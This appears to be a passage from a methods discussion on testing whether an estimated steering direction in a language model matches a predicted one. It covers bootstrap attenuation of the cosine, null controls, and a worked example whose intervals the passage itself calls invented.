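An ordinary bootstrap is unsuitable for the interval around the raw cosine with the prediction, because resampling adds more noise and multiplies the cosine by about 1/√(2 − r). At r = 0.75 the factor is 0.89, so if the observed cosine is 0.52, the resampled cosines would centre on 0.47.

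The null distribution should come from the same procedure with only the link to the concept removed. One option is the coin-toss control, using one toss for all pairs on the same topic and comparing each resulting direction with the prediction. If this null had a standard deviation of 0.577, like the one for the sycophancy pairs in *SteerCheck*, an observed cosine of 0.52 would be unremarkable. The comparison has to use the raw cosine, because dividing only the observed value by its ceiling would make it look more unusual than it is.

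A researcher could also construct a null by keeping the estimate and changing the prediction. For tool calling, they could take the steering direction between the weather and email tools and compute its cosine with the output directions for unrelated pairs of tools. If those cosines are as high as the one for the matching pair, the alignment is not specific to the weather and email tools.

With invented intervals, the worked example might give a raw cosine of 0.52 (0.41 to 0.63), a ceiling of 0.87 (0.80 to 0.91) across topics by one writer, and a ρ of 0.60 (0.48 to 0.72). 95% of the null cosines might fall between −0.31 and 0.31. The prediction would then match the true direction better than chance but still fall well short of it, and we wouldn't yet know whether the same holds for another writer's texts.
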